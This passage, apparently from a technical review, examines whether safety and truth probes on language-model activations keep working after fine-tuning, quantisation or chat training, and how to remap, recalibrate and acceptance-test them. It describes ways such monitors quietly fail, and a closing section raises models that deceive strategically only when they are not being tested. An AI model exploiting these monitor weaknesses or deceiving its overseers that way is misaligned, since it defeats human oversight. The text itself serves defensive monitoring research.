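Often the second model is an update of the first, such as a chat version of a base model, a fine-tuned copy, or the same model with its weights stored in fewer bits. The width, layers and tokeniser normally stay the same, so the old probe can run unchanged on the new activations. It often still ranks prompts well without a map, but its threshold may no longer give the intended false-alarm rate.

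### Why a map may be unnecessary

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of the model it updates, whereas separately trained models start from different random weights. Rotating the space wouldn't improve the fine-tuned model, so the coordinates mostly stay the same. Tsatsos cites a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues, who applied a feature dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version. It preserved 98.85% of the chat model's next-word prediction performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. Between McCann's separately trained copies of Pythia, a dictionary applied without translation mostly did worse than guessing the average.

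How far the activations move depends on the training. In Tsatsos's tests, models updated only with reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 for the same prompt. Distilled models, which were fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96.

Tsatsos applied harmfulness probes from four base models, unchanged, to a distilled and a chat version of each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If rotation were the only change and each class formed a round cloud, a probe would keep a share of *d′* equal to the cosine of the angle. For the distilled models, that would be 82 to 86%, but the probes kept 88 to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's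 weights, where it can't affect the score. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so a large angle doesn't show that an update targeted safety.

### From a base model to its chat version

Truth probes also survive chat training well. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained mean-difference probes on Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to its chat version. On six sets of true and false statements, the transferred probes' accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of probes trained on the chat version itself.

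The refusal direction did not transfer in the same way. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. A direction from an intermediate version, produced by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, cut them to 36%. The base direction also had a very low cosine similarity with the later ones. Some of the difference may arise because Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the most effective direction, and the best place may differ between models. Still, Reblitz-Richardson also found a low cosine similarity between refusal directions in OLMo-3 before and after post-training, which is further evidence that the direction changes.

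Most of the change in a probe's direction seems to happen early in post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes that detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. In two sizes of OLMo, the directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other, but their cosines with the base model's direction were 0.72 and 0.83. A probe's owner can therefore expect more trouble when moving the probe from a base model to a chat model than from one chat model to a slightly later one.

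How well a probe survives an update also depends on the token position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests probes for a text's authorship in six model families before and after post-training. The probes changed little at the tokens of the text but transferred only partially at the position where the model forms its answer. Chat training apparently changes how a model uses its representations more than it changes the representations themselves.

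### The threshold can fail while AUROC holds

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises the scores of all prompts, harmless and harmful, by 1, AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. If the update lowers every score by 1, the threshold flags only 0.04% of harmless prompts and misses more harmful ones. If the update instead increases the standard deviation of the harmless scores by 30% and leaves their mean at 0, the threshold flags 3.7% of harmless prompts.

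Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes on 16 public model updates, two of them on a second dataset as well. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. After the update, the share flagged had at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, so checking only AUROC would not have revealed these shifts.

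Shire and Kim reset the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and using the probe's scores on them. This needed no new labels, and in the nine tests of their first phase it brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

Correcting a probe's false-alarm rate doesn't always improve its overall accuracy. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests the same kind of repair after fine-tuning on a few samples. Recalculating the threshold from harmless prompts raised average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) from 0.602 to 0.713. But in a related test on Llama, accuracy improved in eight of twelve cases and fell in the other four.

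### How fine-tuning makes probes stale

Sometimes the ranking itself gets worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, using four kinds of probe at six layers. The updates included several kinds of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small low-rank correction to its weight matrices. QLoRA does the same on top of a quantised model. With five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons:

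| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is meant to preserve the model's function, so it unsurprisingly disturbs the activations less. Merging the LoRA correction into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the fine-tuning and not from how the model was run. QLoRA's higher figure is harder to interpret because Duan used QLoRA only for safety training, while the LoRA row also includes general instruction training and privacy training.

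The results also depended on what the probe detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for personal information probes, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for "refusal-compliance". Detecting personal information may depend on low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs, and some of the updates specifically trained the models to remove personal information. The practical losses were also larger than the changes in AUROC suggest. For harmfulness, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

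These facts predicted much of the damage in advance. Predicting each loss from the average for similar updates, probes and layers gave a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.64 with the actual losses, and the best learned predictors reached 0.67 to 0.72. The learned predictors improved least on the simple averages when tested on a model left out of their training. Because there were only two models, this is weak evidence of how well they would work on a third.

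Duan compared models before and after complete updates, so the benchmark doesn't measure how quickly the probes degraded. Some indication comes from Bakker and Louizos, who trained probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Probes did not consistently degrade more with 512 examples than with 256, so most of the degradation had probably occurred within 256 examples.

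| Fall in AUROC after refusal training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, one layer | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Anchor similarities, one layer | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Anchor similarities, six layers joined | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |

The probes that used anchor similarities over six layers held up best. Anchors alone can't explain this, because single-layer anchor probes did worse than ordinary probes on the 7B model. Combining layers probably matters more. An ordinary probe trained on all six layers together might have done equally well, but Bakker and Louizos did not report that comparison.

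The experiments reused the old model's anchor activations, which makes sense only because the coordinates stay mostly the same after an update. Recomputing them with the updated model gave mixed results for the six-layer probes. On the 3B model with 512 examples, recomputing increased the loss from 0.033 to 0.058 with QLoRA and from 0.036 to 0.065 with LoRA.

The ordinary probes did much worse here than in Duan's work, where XSTest probes had a median loss of at most 0.010 in each of three updates. The training settings may explain this. A few badly damaged layers can also lower an average without changing the median much.

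### Repairing the ranking with a map

The updated model usually still contains the information a probe needs, even when the old probe fails. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried keeping the old probe and using unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient criterion of an AUROC above 0.70. Recovery was nearly complete for the two most damaged kinds of probe. Harmfulness probes returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update, and personal-information probes to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855.

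A mapped probe also needs a new threshold, because the map doesn't reliably restore the old one. Shire and Kim found that after mapping, the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge maps and in 13 of 27 with Procrustes maps. The shrinkage from ridge regression probably also compresses the scores.

### When the behaviour changes

All four of Duan's probes detect properties of the prompt. Despite its name, the "refusal-compliance" probe uses labels that mark whether an XSTest prompt is safe, not whether the model refuses it. Refusal training leaves those labels correct, so any loss in performance must come from changes in the activations.

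An update can make a behaviour probe's labels wrong. If a developer trains a model to stop giving in to users' wrong opinions, retraining the probe on the old labels would still fit it to the old model's behaviour.

Mapping the new model's activations back to the old ones can have the same problem, as can mapping between separately trained models. Anyone updating a behaviour probe therefore has to collect and label some of the new model's responses before deciding how to repair it.

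### When the traffic changes

The inputs can also change while the model stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. Their main difficulty was long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, where a few harmful sentences barely affect the average. A probe with learned attention weights that took the highest average over any ten-token window missed 9% of attacks in short prompts and 3% in long ones.

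They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. Such a threshold depends on the prompts used to choose it. In Tsatsos's tests, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34% of toxic prompts from another collection, even on the original base models.

A change in the alarm rate after an update can come from the model or from a change in what users send. Running the same stored prompts through both versions isolates the model's effect. But the prompts used to set a new threshold should resemble current traffic, because a threshold set on short questions may produce far too many alarms on long documents.

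### Reuse, recalibrate, map or retrain

Someone planning for updates should keep two sets of prompts, one of ordinary harmless traffic and one with labels for testing. For a behaviour probe, the test labels have to be new. The results on both sets then suggest what to do:

| Result on the updated model | Response |
|---|---|
| AUROC and false-alarm rate are both close to their old values | Reuse the probe unchanged |
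| AUROC has held, but the false-alarm rate has moved | Set a new threshold |
| AUROC has fallen, the labels are still right, but the training texts are gone | Fit a map, then set a new threshold |
| AUROC has fallen and the training texts are available | Retrain |
| The model's behaviour has changed, and the probe is meant to detect it | Collect new labels and retrain |

When a model is quantised, a quick check will usually confirm that the probe can be kept. The full test is worth running after any fine-tuning, even if the training had nothing to do with safety.

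Retraining may be worthwhile even when the old probe still works. Probes trained on Tsatsos's updated models beat the transferred ones on XSTest by 0.006 to 0.033 AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) likewise finds that post-training lowered the error of native truth probes in OLMo-3, regardless of the number of labels.

Setting a new threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate requires many harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts, only about ten score above the threshold, so the true rate could, by chance, be from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

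## Predicting failure before a carried probe is relied on

Carrying a probe to a new model avoids labelling that model's data, but researchers would need those labels to test whether the probe works there. Several checks might warn of failure without labels. Most of the evidence for these checks consists of correlations that researchers noticed after seeing the results, which is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction made beforehand.

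| Check | What it needs | Did anyone test it as a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity, such as CKA | Unlabelled text | One researcher used it to choose layers, with poor results |
| Fit of the map on held-out anchors | Unlabelled text | No, and in hindsight it ranked map types wrongly |
| Fit on text about the property | Unlabelled text of that kind | No |
| Distance to the nearest anchor | Unlabelled text of that kind | No |
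| Share of the probe within the anchors' main directions | The old probe and the anchors | Yes, and it failed |
| Agreement along high-variance directions | Labelled text in the old model | Yes, but to explain transfer, not to rank pairs |
| Success on other models | Labels for several older models | Yes, with mixed results |
| The new model's accuracy on the task | An answer key | No |

### Checks on unlabelled text

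CKA measures how closely the similarities between texts in one model match those in the other, and it is easy to compute from the anchors. In theory it is a poor guide to whether a single direction will carry over, and there is little practical evidence in its favour. The independent researcher who carried probes between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the two layers with the highest CKA, and the probes did badly. Alpman and Altun chose layers by relative depth, partly to avoid the shallow layers where CKA peaks.

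Anyone who fits a map can also see how accurately it predicts held-out anchors. Ranking map types by this accuracy gave the wrong order, partly because the measure includes errors of overall scale, which don't affect a probe's AUROC.

The fit was a better guide among maps of the same type. When Alpman and Altun moved from 0.5 to 0.6 of the models' depth, the average cosine between mapped and true activations rose from 0.55 to 0.60, and the carried probes' average AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.88. Using 20,000 anchors instead of 600 raised the cosine to 0.65 and the AUROC to 0.89. A drop in fit after a change of layer or anchors is a reason to recheck the carried probe, though this rests on very few comparisons.

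A map can also fit neutral text well but fit the probe's own kind of text badly, as Sadeghi and Becker's maps did with truthfulness and sentiment. They mention this as a caveat but do not test whether it predicts retention. Their published figures allow a rough test if each probe is paired with the map that carried it, which runs from the new model back to the old one. Over the twelve cases, retention has a rank correlation of about 0.86 with that map's fit on the probe's own kind of text and about 0.59 with its fit on neutral text. The correlation is only 0.14 with the forward map's fit on the probe's kind of text.

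The 0.86 is promising but fragile because it comes from twelve cases across three models, and five of those cases tie at a retention of 91%. More importantly, none of the probes failed. Qwen's truthfulness probe retained 88% in Gemma even though the map explained only 13% of the variance on those texts. Rejecting every map that explained less than 20% of the variance would have discarded four probes that each retained at least 81%.

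A more direct check on the same texts would be to correlate the old probe's scores in the old model with the carried probe's scores in the new one. If the texts include both harmful and harmless requests, a high correlation means the carried probe ranks them much as the old probe did. A low correlation is harder to interpret, because a carried probe can separate the classes well while pointing in a very different direction from the native probe. The check also doesn't help with behaviour probes, whose correct scores may differ between the models.

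Bakker and Louizos examined whether probes fail on texts that are far from every anchor. Within a single model, probes lost more performance when moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat than the other way round. The average distance to the nearest anchor was also greater when moving to Toxic-chat, but only slightly (69 degrees versus 68). Across all their tests, the association between distance and performance loss was moderate, and they say the distance is not an established general predictor.

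They also tried to improve coverage by drawing half the anchors from each dataset. For probes carried to both a new model and a new dataset, this raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.65 in the harder direction and lowered it from 0.71 to 0.67 in the easier one. If poor coverage were the main cause of failure, the change would probably have had a clearer benefit.

Only one of the checks that need no labels was tested against a threshold set in advance, and it failed. Alpman and Altun required a rank correlation of at least 0.50 between retention and the share of a probe's weight that lies in the anchors' main directions. They found almost no correlation on the four main tasks and a correlation of −0.22 across all seven.

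### A relative of the word-embedding measures

Measures such as Gromov–Hausdorff distance compare the shapes of two embedding spaces, and they can also compare two language models run on the same anchors. In a related test, Bakker and Louizos gave a matching algorithm only the distances among 600 anchors in each model, without indicating which anchor was which. The algorithm matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching.

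Safety probes carried using the recovered matches had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the true matches and 0.55 for random ones. The wrong matches probably did little harm because the algorithm tended to confuse anchors with similar ones. This result is good evidence that the anchors are arranged similarly in the models. It doesn't show that probes carry better between pairs of models with a higher matching rate, which would have to be true for the matching rate to predict failure.

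### What success on older models predicts

Other checks use existing labels for older models. Alpman and Altun predicted that the two models in a pair would agree better along high-variance directions than along low-variance ones, and this held in all 120 combinations of model pair and task. This result favours choosing mean-difference probes.

Variance is less useful for deciding whether to trust a carried probe. Over the 18 later pairs, the tasks where agreement rose most steadily with variance also had the highest retention. This pattern did not hold over the first 12 pairs, at the shallower depth. There, the relation was weakest for hard mathematics problems (a rank correlation of 0.33), yet those probes retained 98%. It was slightly stronger for true answers (0.37), where retention was only 59%.

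The simplest forecast is that a probe will do about as well on the next model as similar probes did on earlier ones. Results from Alpman and Altun's first 12 pairs predicted the median AUROC of the 18 later pairs to within 0.02 on all four main tasks. Bakker and Louizos also used earlier results to choose among source models, testing each candidate probe on the other labelled models and carrying the one with the best average. On BeaverTails, most of the benefit came from having a second source to choose from. The average AUROC was 0.81 with one source, 0.865 with two and 0.864 with five.

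They then fixed these choices and applied the probes to models from outside the original group. The first column of figures is what one would have forecast from the original models:

| AUROC of carried probes | Original models, each held out in turn | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model will choose | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Correct option | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
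| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Correct mathematics solution | 0.780 | not tested | not tested | 0.524 |

The forecast was good for the quizzes but much too optimistic for several of the safety results, although those are based on few unsafe replies. It also didn't predict a complete failure on mathematics with GPT-OSS. Kim and Han's results had the same pattern, with similar scores on four models and a much lower score on Gemma-2. Past success seems to predict results on ordinary models, but a safety team mainly needs warning about the exceptions.

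### The new model's accuracy, and twenty labels

The highest correlation, 0.98 over 36 combinations of quiz and model, is between the new model's accuracy and the AUROC of carried probes for the correct option. Bakker and Louizos call this finding retrospective because measuring accuracy requires the correct answers.

A separate experiment with three Llama models fits the same pattern. Probes carried from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.948, close to the 0.960 of a native probe on the larger model. Probes carried in the opposite direction scored 0.505, compared with 0.682 for a native probe on the smaller model.

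Part of the 0.98 correlation only reflects how easy the questions are. Averaged over models, accuracy ranks the six quizzes in the same order as the AUROC of the *native* probes. Easy quizzes give good probes whether or not the probes are carried, so the correlation overstates how well accuracy predicts the loss from carrying. Question difficulty doesn't explain the result for Llama-3.2-3B, where the native probe worked and the carried ones did not.

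Correlations like these may not hold up on larger samples. Two word-embedding measures, eigenvector similarity and Gromov–Hausdorff distance, also looked strong on eight or nine language pairs but did much worse on 556. The correlations for language models come from three models in one case and six in the other. Nobody should use these measures to approve or reject a probe until the measures have predicted failures in models that were not used to find the correlations.

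Meanwhile, a handful of labels gives a better warning than any of these checks. Suppose someone labels ten positive and ten negative examples on the new model. A probe that only guesses has an average AUROC of 0.5 on such a sample, with a standard deviation of

√((10 + 10 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 10)) ≈ 0.13

With twenty labels, a probe that is no better than chance will score an AUROC above 0.72 only about one time in twenty, while a probe with a true AUROC of 0.9 will nearly always score above it. The mathematics probe on GPT-OSS and the TruthfulQA probes on Llama-3.2-3B would most likely have failed this test. Twenty labels are enough to catch a probe that doesn't work at all, but too few to tell a good probe from a mediocre one.

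### Setting the threshold

A probe that passes still needs a threshold, and the harmless text used to set it affects the false-alarm rate more than whether the probe is carried or native. Alpman and Altun set a threshold that flagged 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection collection, then applied it to XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words. The carried mean-difference probes flagged 31% of those safe prompts, and the native ones 27%.

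They then set the threshold on half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, measured false alarms on the other half, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The carried probes now flagged an average of 5.0% of the held-out safe prompts and caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for native probes.

Only the share of unsafe prompts caught shows whether the probe works. The 5.0% is not evidence of this, because if the two halves are random samples of the same prompts, a threshold that flags 5% of one half will flag about 5% of the other for any score, even a random number.

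The rate also varied a lot around the average. In about one split in twenty, the carried probes flagged 10% or more of the safe prompts, at least twice the target. Some of this variation comes from measuring the rate on only 125 prompts, but someone who sets a threshold once will get the rate from a single split, which may be far from the average.

Lower targets require more harmless prompts to set the threshold. At a target of 1%, the carried probes flagged 1.3% of harmless prompts on average and caught 70% of unsafe ones. A stricter rule guarantees that the expected rate stays within the target. With 125 harmless prompts, it sets the threshold at the score ranked 0.99 × 126 from the bottom, rounded up, which is the 125th and highest score. The carried probes then caught only 48% of unsafe prompts, because one unusual harmless prompt determined the threshold.

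The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often attacks occur. On the prompt-injection collection, carried probes caught 85% of injections at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, 46% of alarms are real if one prompt in 100 is an injection, but only 8% are real if one in 1,000 is. In the latter case, a native probe trained on 64 labels raises the share to 9%.

### An acceptance test

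These results suggest a simple test before anyone relies on a carried probe. The tester sets the threshold on recent harmless traffic, then keeps it fixed while running the probe on labelled unsafe prompts and a new set of harmless ones. The harmless prompts must be new because a threshold set above the scores of all the old ones cannot raise alarms on them.

If the probe catches 81 of 100 unsafe prompts, the margin of error at the 95% level is

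1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 100) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly be 73% or 89%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 240 prompts, and halving it takes 400. A hundred prompts are also too few to establish a gap like the one between 81% and 86%. With separate samples for the carried and native probes, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 860 unsafe prompts for each. Running both probes on the same prompts should reduce the number.

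Suppose the probe flags none of 300 harmless prompts. If its true false-alarm rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at *p* = 0.0099. We can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%.

However, this test can reject an acceptable probe. A probe with a true false-alarm rate of 0.25%, well within the 1% limit, has only a 47% chance of raising no alarm on 300 harmless prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a tester can allow up to four alarms and still conclude that the rate is below 1%, and the same probe passes about 89% of the time. Harmless traffic is usually plentiful, so the larger test is probably worth running.

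Unsafe examples take the most work to collect, especially for behaviour probes. Only 1.0% of OLMo-3-7B's replies to the BeaverTails prompts were unsafe, so finding 100 unsafe ones would take about 10,000 replies. At the 9.0% rate on Toxic-chat, it would take about 1,100.

Someone who has 100 labelled unsafe prompts can also train a native probe, which needed at most 57 labels to match a carried one in Alpman and Altun's main comparison. It makes sense to train on some of the labels and use the rest to compare the two probes. Combining the probes seems to add little. Alpman and Altun trained native probes on up to 16 labels with a penalty for moving away from the carried direction, and the combined probe clearly beat both the native and carried probes on only one of four tasks. With 16 labels for true answers, it scored 0.834, compared with 0.817 for the native probe and 0.822 for the carried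 one.

### Rare, strategic and hidden behaviour

The margins above assume that the test examples are independent and resemble the inputs the probe will be used on. Test examples are often not independent. Alpman and Altun's 600 sycophancy prompts cover only 32 claims, and the 300 used for testing share no claims with the 300 used for training. If the probe gets either all or none of the prompts about each claim right, the test set is equivalent to fewer than 32 independent examples, and the margin around 81% grows from 4 points to at least 14. Similarly, a hundred deceptive replies from five scenarios may provide little more information than five independent examples.

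Probes are also hard to test on very rare behaviour. If none of 300 sampled replies is deceptive, the rate of deception is probably below 1%, but that still allows up to 10,000 deceptive replies in a million. The sample also contains no deceptive replies to test the probe on. Evaluators can produce some by instructing the model to deceive, but the test then measures only how well the probe detects instructed deception. A model that deceives strategically might do so only in situations the evaluators did not think of, or only when nothing suggests it is being tested.

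Labels are least reliable for hidden behaviour. If evaluators miss deception in the new model's reply, they will label the reply honest. A probe that correctly flags it will then appear to have raised a false alarm, so a strict limit on false alarms could lead evaluators to reject a probe for detecting deception they missed.
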